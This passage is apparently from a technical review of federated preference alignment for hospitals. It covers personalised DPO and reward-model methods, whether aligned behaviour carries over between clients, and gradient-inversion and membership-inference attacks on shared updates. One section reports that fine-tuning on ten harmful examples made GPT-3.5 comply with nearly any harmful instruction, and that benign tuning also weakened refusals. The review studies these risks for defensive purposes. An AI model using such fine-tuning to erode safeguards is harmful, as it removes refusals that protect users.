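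The experiments used five clients with 120 preference pairs each. On pairs of Reddit comments, pFedDPO predicted about 80% of the labels and FedDPO about 82%. On HH-RLHF, one chart shows about 95% for pFedDPO and 92% for FedDPO, but a chart of the individual clients puts pFedDPO's average at only 90% to 92%. All of these accuracies were measured on the training pairs, so they show only how well the models fit labels they had already seen. Jiang and Sarkar also divided the pairs at random, so the clients had little to personalise.

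pFedDPO did make optimisation smoother. Its final gradient norm on the Reddit data was about 0.02, compared with 0.2 for FedDPO, and the measured difference between clients' gradients fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200. Part of that fall could be ordinary training progress. Jiang and Sarkar suggest separating the two effects by measuring the gradients at the same point with the adapters switched on and off, but they have not yet done so.

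The design also loses LoRA's advantage of small uploads. In every round, each client uploads changes to all 82 million base weights, over 250 times as many numbers as clients upload in FedPDPO for a model of the same size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each hospital would have to train and upload 7 billion numbers per round.

### A short vector for each client

A hospital that joins late would have to train its own private layers. FedVPA-GP, the method of Koo and colleagues, avoids this by describing each client with a vector $z$ of 32 numbers. All clients train one selector, which uses $z$ when choosing between two answers. As in FedBis, the server then uses the selector to label answers and train a policy. The policy also receives $z$, so it could write differently for different hospitals.

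An encoder works out $z$ from a client's preference pairs. For each pair, it takes the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers and converts it into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for $z$. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises distributions that stray from a default, called the prior. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the penalty is

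$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{32}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

The penalty is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, in which case $z$ is random noise that carries no information about the client. The improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty when there are plenty of pairs, but may not when there are few. $z$ then becomes closer to noise and the selector learns to ignore it, a failure called posterior collapse. Federated training makes this more likely because a client with only one kind of preference has no examples of the contrast that $z$ is supposed to capture.

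Koo and colleagues replace the standard prior with a weighted mixture of the other clients' distributions, and each client learns which of the others to weight most. The server also sorts the clients into equal-sized clusters according to their average $z$, and training pulls each client towards a reference point for its cluster. The reference points start at right angles to each other, which keeps the clusters apart.

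In the main experiment, half the clients held only helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, and the other half only harmlessness pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained policy won against the untrained Gemma-2B, with a GPT-4-class model as the judge. FedVPL uses $z$ with the standard prior and no clusters.

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
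|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| FedVPL | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

With ten clients, FedVPL improves helpfulness over FedDPO by 14.5 points, compared with 20.9 for FedVPA-GP. A selector that did not use $z$ should have done no better than the shared models, so the collapse that Koo and colleagues describe was at most partial.

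The approach looks most useful for newcomers. In a test with 20 clients, ten took no part in training, and the encoder inferred their vectors afterwards from their own pairs. FedVPA-GP's helpfulness score was 65.3% for the clients it had trained on and 63.2% for the newcomers, while FedVPL's score fell from 56.2% to 49.2%. So a hospital could join without further training, though it would still need some labelled pairs.

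These scores are much less certain than they look. Each evaluation used at most 30 samples, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. Koo and colleagues also prompted the judge to choose the answer that is "more helpful and harmless", so it is unclear how they obtained separate scores for the two qualities.

The published formula for the selector raises a more basic problem. It gives the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B as

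$$b(A,B) + c(z),$$

where $b$ depends on the answers and $c$ depends only on $z$. If the same two answers appear in the opposite order, $b$ should change sign but $c$ stays the same. A fixed $z$ can therefore make the selector favour whichever answer comes first, but cannot turn a preference for the more helpful answer into a preference for the safer one. The code that produced the results probably lets $z$ interact with the answers in some way that the formula omits. There is no local-only baseline here either.

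### One shared starting point

Kim and colleagues give each client its own copy of the shared reward model, without private layers or client vectors. They started from the FedAvg model described earlier, which 40 clients with opposed tastes had trained and which predicted 50.4% of their choices. Each client then fine-tuned its copy on its own pairs, and after ten training steps the average accuracy was 93.5%. Ten steps use only 160 pairs, so even a small hospital could do this.

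The explanation is that the clients agree about what distinguishes two answers and disagree about which they like. To predict choices between a humorous and a serious answer, a reward model must detect humour and then decide whether humour is good. In a simplified version, the reward gap is

$$m = v \cdot f(x, y_1, y_2),$$

where $f$ measures how much more humorous the first answer is and $v$ is the client's taste. Suppose half the clients train until $v = 5$ and the other half until $v = -5$. The average is $v = 0$, which predicts 50% for every pair. But all the clients have been improving $f$ in the same direction, so averaging keeps what they learned about humour. A client then only has to learn its own $v$. The averaging that gave the two hospitals a useless compromise in the previous section can give them a good place to start.

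When the groups are unequal, their preferences no longer fully cancel. If three quarters of the clients have $v = 5$, the average is 2.5, and the minority must first undo the majority's preference. This happened in Kim and colleagues' test with unequal groups, where ten local steps did not improve on the 61.8% that FedAvg had reached after 200 rounds. On the pairs the shared model got wrong, the average reward gap was −27.0, compared with −2.3 when the groups were equal. A local step moved the gap in the right direction for nearly all of these pairs, but ten steps were too few to make it positive.

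Kim and colleagues also measure how steadily local training proceeds, using a quantity called the gradient quotient. For a gradient $g$, step size $\eta$ and $P$ parameters, it is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left|\frac{g_p(\theta - \eta g(\theta))}{g_p(\theta)} - 1\right|,$$

the average relative change in the gradient after one step. A low value means that successive steps point in much the same direction and add up. With equal groups, it was 0.10 for the FedAvg model and 1.14 for a model trained on the pooled pairs. The pooled model also started at chance, but reached only 52.2% after ten local steps.

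Pooling does not necessarily give a worse start. The pooled model's reward gaps on test pairs averaged about 16 in absolute value, but half had the wrong sign. Predicting 50% every time would have given a much lower loss, so the model was badly overconfident. When Kim and colleagues made the learning rate ten times smaller, most of FedAvg's advantage disappeared. At the original rate, the advantage grew as clients took more local steps before averaging. Client drift, which FedProx and SCAFFOLD try to suppress, therefore seems to help here, because each client's model moves toward that client's own preferences and averaging then cancels out the opposing ones.

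The remedy for unequal groups is to sample them equally. When the server drew one client from each true group in every round, plus one at random, accuracy after ten local steps rose from 61.8% to 92.4%. FedGD does this without knowing the groups in advance:

1. For the first half of the rounds, the server trains several temporary reward models. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the one with the lowest loss on its validation pairs.
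2. The server fixes the resulting groups and discards the temporary models.
3. For the second half, it trains a new shared reward model, sampling the groups equally and giving each group that takes part in a round the same weight in the average.
4. Each client fine-tunes a copy of that model on its own pairs.

In the test with four unequal groups, FedGD recovered all four exactly. It also reached 91.0% when limited to two groups, because it separated the clients who wanted elementary answers from those who wanted PhD-level ones. That was the only uneven split, since tastes in humour were balanced.

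Training plain FedAvg for longer worked almost as well. After 400 rounds, the total FedGD used, it reached 90.6% with ten local steps and 93.8% with eighty, which matched FedGD with eighty. Balancing therefore mostly reduces the number of local steps needed. That matters for phones, but a hospital with its own graphics processor could easily run eighty steps and skip the search for groups.

### Are groups of similar clients better?

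FedBiscuit and several other methods train a separate model for each cluster of similar clients, on the assumption that averaging opposite preferences does harm. Kim and colleagues dispute this. They trained one reward model on the pooled pairs of each true group, which is equivalent to perfect clustering. After 200 rounds, these models averaged 92.2% before fine-tuning and 91.5% after ten local steps, two points below the shared model.

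That comparison confounds grouping with training method, because the group models used pooled training and the shared model used FedAvg. Kim (2026) made a cleaner comparison in an earlier dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, by running FedAvg separately within each true group. The group models were again better at first, but the shared model overtook them after a little fine-tuning, probably because it had learned from forty clients and each group model from ten. The true groups of real annotators are unknown, so Kim clustered those clients by how similar their locally trained models' predictions were. In that experiment, the shared model was ahead even before fine-tuning.

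Models trained on the true groups and a single shared model perform similarly as starting points for local training. In the 400-round experiment with equal groups, the true-group models reached 92.2% and the shared model 92.5% after ten local steps. After eighty steps, they were at 91.6% and 94.7%. FedBiscuit's clustering did far worse, with 66.9% after ten steps and 71.5% after eighty. Its averaging rule barely changes each model in a round, which is probably much of the reason. The result is therefore stronger evidence against FedBiscuit's version of clustering than against clustering in general.

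Clusters still have one clear advantage because they can work without local training. A hospital with nobody to run the fine-tuning would get about 92% accuracy from the correct group's model and 50% from the shared one, but it would need enough labelled pairs to tell which group it belongs to.

The synthetic data are also unusually well suited to a shared starting point. A language model wrote each pair of answers to differ in one obvious style, and every client judged them by that style. Hospitals may judge the same two summaries by different criteria, such as drug doses at one and social circumstances at another. Joint training could still learn both features, but fewer clients would contribute to each, and their preferences would not be neat opposites that cancel out.

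### What do real annotators gain?

Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on 34 people who had compared Reddit summaries, treating each person as a client. Because they included a local-only baseline, this is the most informative test of whether clients gain from joining. The table shows average accuracy on each person's held-out choices after 240 local steps, for three base models.

| Training before the local steps | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma-2B |
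|---|---|---|---|
| None (local-only) | 54.6% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Pooled pairs | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| FedAvg | 63.0% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| FedGD | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

On the smallest model, FedGD beat FedAvg by 1.4 points, or 24 of the 1,700 test pairs, in a single run. Accuracy varied widely between annotators, with standard deviations of 6.8 points for FedGD and 9.1 for FedAvg. FedGD's lead on all three models is mildly encouraging, but the annotators had followed common criteria, so these data could not show a large benefit from balancing groups.

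Joining brought a larger gain, with FedGD beating the local-only baseline by 9.8 points on the smallest model, 9.2 on the middle one and 4.6 on Gemma-2B. The gain may be smaller on Gemma-2B because a stronger base model has less to learn from the other clients, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

Part of the gain may come from longer training. The local-only model stopped after 240 steps, or 3,840 pairs, which is less than one pass over the average annotator's data. FedGD's clients had already taken an average of about 880 local steps each while training the shared reward model. A hospital working alone would keep training until its accuracy on validation pairs stopped rising, so the comparison understates what it could achieve.

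Even with a more accurate reward model, a hospital would still have to align its own policy with that model or pay for a server to do so. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the extra accuracy leads to better summaries. Five personalised reward models could mean training five separate policies, which would bring back much of the work that sharing a reward model was supposed to avoid.

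## Does aligned behaviour carry over from one party to another?

Kim and colleagues measured whether joining gives a person a better reward model for that person's own choices. The hospitals also need to know whether the finished model works well for a hospital that never joined, and whether a habit that one hospital's clinicians taught it, such as leaving out drug doses that are not in the chart, carries over to drafts for another hospital's patients. Papers often call all three generalisation, but a model can do well on one and badly on the others.

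### Three questions and their tests

The tests start from a table with a row for each training set and a column for each client's held-out preference pairs. The numbers below, which are invented, give the percentage of pairs that a model ranks as the clinicians did.

| Trained on pairs from | General hospital | Children's hospital | Cancer centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 55 | 54 | 53 |
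| General hospital | 70 | 62 | 58 |
| Children's hospital | 61 | 68 | 56 |
| Cancer centre | 57 | 55 | 72 |
| All three | 73 | 71 | 70 |
| The other two | 62 | 63 | 59 |

Joining helps the general and children's hospitals on their own data but hurts the cancer centre. In the row for all three hospitals, the first two each score 3 points higher than under their own models, while the cancer centre scores 2 points lower. An average over the columns would hide that loss.

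The last row shows how well the joint model serves each client when that client is left out of training. Training at the other two hospitals raises the cancer centre's score from 53 to 59. That would be useful on the centre's first day, but it is well short of the 72 it could reach with its own pairs. The general hospital's model alone scores only a point lower, so adding a second partner made almost no difference. A newcomer might supply a few labels before the test, which makes the task easier. *LoRe* (2025), which describes a method for personalising reward models, reports accuracy for such newcomers separately from accuracy on new pairs judged by people in the training data.

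The table cannot show whether a particular behaviour spreads, because each cell averages over every kind of pair. Suppose only the cancer centre's clinicians reject drafts with invented doses. The hospitals would have to train the joint model twice, once with those pairs and once with unrelated pairs from the cancer centre in their place, and count invented doses in drafts for the children's hospital. If the rate is 20% without those pairs and 8% with them, the behaviour has spread. The hospitals should also count how often the model now omits doses that are in the chart, because it may learn to avoid real doses as well as invented ones. A test of refusals would work the same way, using harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

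### Gains on a client's own data

Ye and colleagues published a table of this kind in 2024, but for instruction tuning rather than preference alignment. Each of four clients held 5,000 examples from a different domain. The tests covered conversation (scored out of ten), school mathematics, short programming tasks and the sentiment of financial news.

| Trained on | Conversation | Mathematics | Code | Finance |
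|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 4.288 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Mathematics | 4.213 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 |
| Code | 4.100 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 |
| Finance | 2.213 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 |
| All four, with FedAvg | 4.600 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 |

The joint model had the best average rank, which Ye and colleagues took as evidence that collaboration between diverse institutions works. But it beat the specialist in conversation and lost in the other three domains. The loss in code was five problems out of 164, so it means little. The published average ranks seem to have been calculated by dividing by five instead of four. The joint model's should be 1.75, not 1.4, though the order of the models stays the same.

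The finance client shows that a client can rank well on average and still do worse on its own task. Its training answers averaged three tokens because they only named a sentiment, and the model it trained alone was poor at conversation. Joining the federation lowered its finance score by 0.029 and doubled its conversation score. A bank that only classifies news would do better training alone, but one that also wants an assistant might accept the lower finance score.

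The scores outside a client's own domain are harder to interpret because the table has no row for the untrained model. The code client's model scored 0.511 on finance and the general client's scored 0.220, but the table does not show whether code training helped or general training did harm. Ye and colleagues also did not test leaving a client out from training.

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a more complete table, although for clinical prediction rather than preferences. It used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three hospital systems (the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston). The model learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a laboratory order or a transfer. Simple classifiers then use its internal representation of the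 first 24 hours to predict 12 outcomes, including death and mechanical ventilation. The scores below, averaged over those outcomes, give the chance that a classifier assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Event model trained at | Chicago | Northwestern | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.766 |
| Northwestern | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
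| Beth Israel | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.798 |
| All three, with FedAvg | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| All three, pooled | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

When the hospitals could use all their own data, they gained nothing from federated training. FedAvg matched Chicago's own model and scored slightly below the other two hospitals' models. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that federation preserves most of the pooled model's performance and that the harder problem is making one hospital's data useful at another. The first conclusion is fair in absolute terms, since all the scores are close. But pooling improved on the local models by only 0.008 to 0.020, and FedAvg achieved none of that gain.

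Momentum at the server made little difference. FedAdam, which adapts the size of the server's updates, did far worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.17 below the pooled model. Most of FedAvg's improvement came within five to ten rounds, so more frequent averaging would probably not have closed the gap.

### Clients that never took part

Burkhart and colleagues also trained a federated model at two of the hospital systems and tested it at the third. When the third had few training examples, the federated model generally outperformed one trained only on that hospital system's own data. The local model caught up after roughly 3,000 examples, though the number varied with the hospital and the measure. If preferences are at all like clinical events in this respect, a hospital with a few hundred preference pairs might benefit from a model it did not help train.

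Each hospital appears to have fitted the final classifiers on its own labelled patients, even when the event model came from elsewhere. If so, the experiment shows only that a borrowed representation helps a hospital that has labels, which is easier than helping one that has none.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested whether a language model could mark every medical problem, treatment, test and drug in clinical notes from a collection not used in its training. After federated training on three collections, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score of 0.852 on a fourth, compared with an average of 0.756 for models trained on one collection. F1 combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The fourth collection is not wholly new, because part of it comes from Beth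 Israel Deaconess, which also supplied one of the training sets.

The federated model was tested on notes from Yale, a hospital system that had supplied no training data. It scored 0.730, compared with 0.397 for the untrained model and 0.733 for a model trained on the pooled notes. Most of the gain over the untrained model could come from learning the task. The test can't rule this out because it didn't include a model trained at a single hospital outside Yale. It was also small, with 291 sentences from four patients.

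In the same study, adding a third client lowered the score on the first client's own notes from 0.850 to 0.803. The score also fell with pooled training, but only from 0.856 to 0.840, so averaging explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the third client's collection brought different kinds of entities and noisier annotation.

Marking a drug name has a right answer that clinicians at any hospital would mostly accept. There is less evidence on whether shared models work for newcomers when the task depends on preferences. In the newcomer test by Koo and colleagues, the shared models worked about as well for simulated clients that had not taken part in training as for those that had. FedDPO's helpfulness win rate was 46.4% for clients that had taken part and 47.3% for newcomers, and its harmlessness rates were 78.6% and 79.2%. This is to be expected, because the newcomers'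 pairs came from the same dataset and expressed the same two preferences. The experiment therefore does not test how well a shared model would work for a hospital whose clinicians want something that no earlier client wanted.

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used opinion data from the Pew Research Center to train a model that predicts how real groups of people will answer survey questions. The model is given some of a group's answers as examples and predicts the rest without changing its parameters. They trained it with FedAvg on 60% of the groups and held out the other 40%. On the held-out groups, its predictions scored about 4% higher than those of a centrally trained model.

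The federated model's advantage may come from extra training. Each group made six passes of local training per federated round, while the central model made one pass over each group's data per epoch. The federated model ran for 1,300 rounds and the central model for 1,300 epochs, so the federated model had about six times as many passes. The reported 46% faster convergence compares 634 federated rounds with 1,180 central epochs. Measured in passes, the federated model converged more slowly, taking 3,804 passes compared with 1,180 for the central model.

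For a new group, a comparison with simpler baselines would be more useful. Srewa and colleagues did not report how well the training groups' average answer predicts a new group's opinions, or how well a model trained only on the new group's own examples would do. If most groups agree on most questions, the average alone could score highly.

### Do learned preferences hold on new prompts and answers?

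When a hospital adopts another hospital's model, its charts differ from those the model was trained on, and its own software may write different drafts. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of change in pooled training in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They compared an ordinary reward model with a DPO policy trained on the same preference pairs, using the policy's implicit reward as its score.

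The reward model and the DPO judge did equally well on new pairs from the training source, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other sources, the reward model was ahead in over 90%, and the DPO judge's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and 7 at most. The DPO judge did worse both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the answers.

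Lin and colleagues then used each judge to label fresh answers for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model and to 11.1% with the DPO judge. A modest difference in accuracy between judges can therefore affect how much a policy improves from further training on their labels.

One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the relative odds of the two answers in each pair, so it puts little restriction on answers that nobody compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues formally that the derivation of DPO drops a constraint that RLHF keeps, so DPO allows additional solutions, and its policy may generalise poorly when the preference data cover a narrow range. Preference data from a children's hospital are naturally narrow in this way. RLHF partly addresses the problem because its reward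 model also scores new answers from the policy.

This gives some support to methods that share a separate judge, and to the reward head that Zhu and colleagues added to DPO. The support is weak because Lin and colleagues mostly tested the DPO policy as a judge, whereas a hospital would use it to write text, and because a 3-point loss is small compared with the losses that preference conflict caused in earlier experiments.

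Reward models can also carry over between languages. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that reward models trained in English beat those trained in the target language by 3% to 4% on average on a multilingual benchmark. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports that a reward model trained in one language can align a policy in another, for both summarisation and dialogue. Human judges sometimes preferred the resulting policy to one aligned with a same-language reward model.

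These findings are encouraging for a federation that spans several countries, but they concern the easier part of the problem, because a change of language alters the text far more than it alters what makes an answer good. Two hospitals may instead write in the same language but disagree about how complete an answer should be. A reward model that transferred perfectly between them would apply the first hospital's preferences to the second.

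### Does one client's safety training reach another's prompts?

The alignment experiment by Ye and colleagues cannot show whether aligned behaviour carries over between clients, because every client held a random share of the same harmlessness labels. Koo and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying how many of ten clients held only harmlessness pairs, while the rest held only helpfulness pairs. FedBiscuit gives all clients the same policy, so behaviour learned from some clients' data is available to all of them. Its harmlessness win rate against the untrained model was 70.2% when two clients held harmlessness pairs, 75.1% with five and 78.2% with eight.

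It is unclear whether safe behaviour carried over from the two clients with harmlessness pairs to the other eight. Every run included harmlessness pairs, so the helpfulness pairs may have produced part of the improvement. The differences are also small for an evaluation with so few samples. Finally, the scores combine the helpfulness clients' prompts with the others, and testing for carry-over requires scoring them separately.

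Koo and colleagues say an advantage of their personalised method is that it can switch between helpful and harmless modes according to the client's vector. But a hospital that asked for helpful answers would not want its vector to turn off refusals, and the published win rates do not show whether it does.

Research inside single companies suggests that the content of the training matters a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Anthropic models. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not behaviour in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly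 and that attempts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

One hospital's preference pairs look more like the training that improved results only on its own test. A clinician's choice shows the model which of two drafts about a patient was better, but the model has to infer why. Kutasov and colleagues also saw improvement from training on documents that explain how the model should behave and why. Hospitals could write such a document together and share it freely, since it would contain no patient data. Whether training on it would help a behaviour spread in federated training is an open question.

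### Does shared safety behaviour survive local tuning?

Most of the personalised methods let each client continue training, which can undo what the model learned in federated training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. The second result matters more for hospitals, because a clinician who labels drafts for brevity has no reason to suspect that the labels affect refusals.

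The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that a shared preference may last longer under local training when the reward gaps are large. Ten steps of local training corrected 92% of the pairs that the shared reward model got wrong when the gaps were small, as with equal groups, but only 2% when unequal groups had made the gaps large. These were preferences about style, but the same would presumably apply to a reward model that favours refusals. If it favours them by a small margin, a few contrary local labels could reverse the preference. A large margin would withstand short tuning but might not withstand long tuning, because in the experiments eighty local steps after more federated rounds let the minority's clients largely undo the majority's preferences.

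This creates a trade-off between quick adaptation and stable safety behaviour, which accuracy on preference pairs does not show. Kim and colleagues want a shared model with small reward gaps, so that each client can adapt it quickly, but the hospitals want safety behaviour that local tuning does not easily change. The hospitals could, for example, keep shared safety pairs in every client's local training while letting stylistic preferences change. They would then need to repeat the refusal tests at each hospital after local tuning, because a test of the shared model applies only to the untuned version.

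### The cells that remain empty

Kim and colleagues compared federated training with training alone on preference data from 34 real annotators. All 34 took part in the federated training, so the study did not test how well the model works for a client left out of it. The experiments that tested real newcomers involved predicting clinical events, extracting medical terms or estimating survey answers. None of the preference experiments described here trained a model on several hospitals' judgements of drafts and tested it at another hospital.

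These experiments also lack a controlled test of whether aligned behaviour spreads from one client to others. Such a test would compare two joint training runs that differ only in whether one client teaches the behaviour, and would measure the results on the other clients' prompts. The experiments have not measured the same refusals before federated training, after it, and after each client's local tuning.

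In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues were still proposing benchmarks that would divide existing preference datasets by language, domain or demographic group. Dividing a dataset by domain would test whether aligned behaviour carries over to new inputs, but it would not test whether it carries over to a new institution if the same pool of people had judged every part.

Researchers could fill in one row with data they already have. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which studies personalised reward models trained on pooled data, divides 40 annotators of Reddit summaries into two equal groups. One group supplies the training data, and each person in the other supplies 50 pairs for adaptation before the test. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar split, with public reward models standing in for people. Repeating the federated experiment of Kim and colleagues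 with half the annotators held out would show how much a newcomer gains from 50 pairs. If Kim and colleagues are right that clients share the features and differ in which side they favour, 50 pairs may be enough to learn which side a newcomer favours. A hospital whose clinicians judge by a feature that no earlier client cared about would need many more.

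## What can leak when the records stay at home?

How much of a hospital's charts someone else could recover from joint training depends on what that person receives.

The server's operator usually sees the most. In plain FedAvg, the server receives each hospital's update separately and knows the model it started from. The literature calls a server "curious" if its operator follows the protocol but analyses the updates, and a rogue employee or a hacker who broke in would have the same view. A fellow client receives only the shared model before and after a round, but it can subtract its own part. If $G$ is the average update of $c$ equally weighted clients and $G_{\text{own}}$ is the client's own, the average of the others is

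$$\frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

With two hospitals, this is exactly the other hospital's update. A user of the finished model sees no updates and can only prompt it or, if the hospitals release the weights, inspect them.

Some of the text an attacker appears to recover may be guesswork. Discharge summaries are full of stock phrases that a language model could produce without access to any update. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) therefore define leakage in *Federated Agent Optimization* as the success of the best attack that uses the uploads minus the success of the best attack that doesn't.

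### How an update can contain its training text

Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply their inputs $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give outputs $Y = XW$. Each row of $X$ is a list of numbers representing one token. The gradient of the loss for that matrix is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = X^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y},$$

so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token representations. If the text had only one token, every column would be a multiple of that token's representation. With $b$ tokens, the columns lie in a space of at most $b$ dimensions, out of the $d$ dimensions that make up the model's width.

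An attack called *DAGER* (2024) combines this with the fact that tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. The attack checks which tokens lie in the space, since tokens from the text do and others almost certainly do not. In later layers, a token's representation also depends on the words before it, so the same check can recover the order. From one gradient, the attack recovered 16 film reviews from GPT-2 almost perfectly, and 128 from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

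The check stops working when the number of tokens approaches the model's width, because the space then includes nearly everything. On GPT-2, which is 768 dimensions wide, the share of words recovered fell from 98% with 32 reviews to 3% with 64. Larger models are wider, so a single update can reveal more text.

Hospital charts may be too long for this attack. The San Francisco charts averaged more words than LLaMA-2 7B has dimensions (4,096), so a single preference pair could exceed the attack's limit. The attack might still reveal which words a chart contains, because in models like LLaMA-2 a repeated word adds no new direction in the first layer. Even a list of a patient's drugs and diagnoses would be a serious leak.

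These tests used sentiment classification and next-word prediction, not DPO. The same argument should apply to DPO, because its gradient subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's, and changing a sign does not change the space the representations span.

### Adapters, local training and averaging

Training for several steps before sending an update offers little protection by itself. After a client trained GPT-2 for ten passes on 16 reviews, *DAGER* still recovered 95% of the words, and *SOMP* (2026) reported the same figure for a newer attack. The model's weights probably changed so little that the total update still resembled a single gradient. The amount of text matters more. In the FedDPO experiment by Ye and colleagues, one round covered 320 preference pairs per client, far more text than 16 short reviews.

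A LoRA adapter gives a curious server much less information. The server sees gradients only for the two thin matrices, so the space those gradients span has at most as many dimensions as the adapter's rank. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that the rank is typically between 1 and 64, and that the attack needs a text with no more tokens than the rank. *DAGER* recovered about 95% of the text from LoRA updates, but in a test that used a rank of 256.

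Other adapters can leak far more. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked bottleneck adapters, which work like the bottleneck layer in FedPDPO. They recovered batches of 128 short texts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost perfectly. Their main tests used adapters half as wide as the model, and narrower ones leaked less. FedPDPO avoids this leak because its clients do not share their bottleneck layers.

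A dishonest server could get around the rank limit. Sami and colleagues designed an attack in which the server distributes a base model and adapters altered so that different LoRA matrices capture different tokens. The hospitals could block this attack by downloading the base model from its publisher and comparing checksums.

Freezing the word-embedding layer and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, have also proved weak safeguards, although both were thought to hinder attackers. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025) showed in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that an attack on BERT-type models remained effective with both in place.

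Until recently, averaging updates over several clients seemed to prevent one client from recovering another's training data exactly. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that succeeds despite the averaging. It finds a few sentences that fit the average update, subtracts their gradients, and searches what remains for more. In one test, four other clients each held 32 film-review fragments of up to 16 tokens, and the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 after subtraction.

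The attack has limits that matter for hospitals. Recovery fell towards zero as the amount of text grew. The abstract reports 100% precision, but a fifth of the accepted sentences were wrong at 64 tokens and a third at 96. The attack works best on one family of model designs, and it relies on gradients of the input and output word tables, which LoRA normally leaves frozen. FedRLHF and pFedDPO exchange changes to the policy's weights, so they would expose more of this signal than FedDPO does. Secure aggregation would not stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the average.

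In *SoK*, a broad review, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) reach a more reassuring conclusion, calling gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in realistic systems. They tested mainly image models, and *DAGER* appeared a month later, so their conclusion is less reliable for text. Still, none of the tests described here recovered long documents from a low-rank LoRA update when the server followed the protocol. A hospital that sends such an update after training on hundreds of charts faces a smaller risk than the headline figures suggest, though nobody has shown that the risk is zero.

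### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference has a narrower goal than reconstruction. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. If the training data came from a cancer centre, confirming that a patient's record was used reveals that the patient was treated there.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether a preference pair was in the training data. For each answer, the test divides the probability under the aligned model by the probability under a reference model. It then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's, and a large difference suggests that the model was trained on the pair. DPO is especially exposed because its loss pushes these two ratios apart for every training pair.

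Under PPO, only the reward model trains on the pairs, so the policy learns from them indirectly. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods using AUROC, the probability that a random training pair gets a higher score than a random pair from outside the training data. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model and data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
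| GPT-2, Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

In the film-review task, the model only had to prefer positive text. Mistral-7B learned this rule almost at once and applied it equally well to new pairs, so the training pairs did not stand out. Judging discharge summaries is probably closer to judging technical answers. Feng and colleagues' theoretical analysis also predicts a higher risk for smaller datasets, such as a hospital's few hundred pairs.

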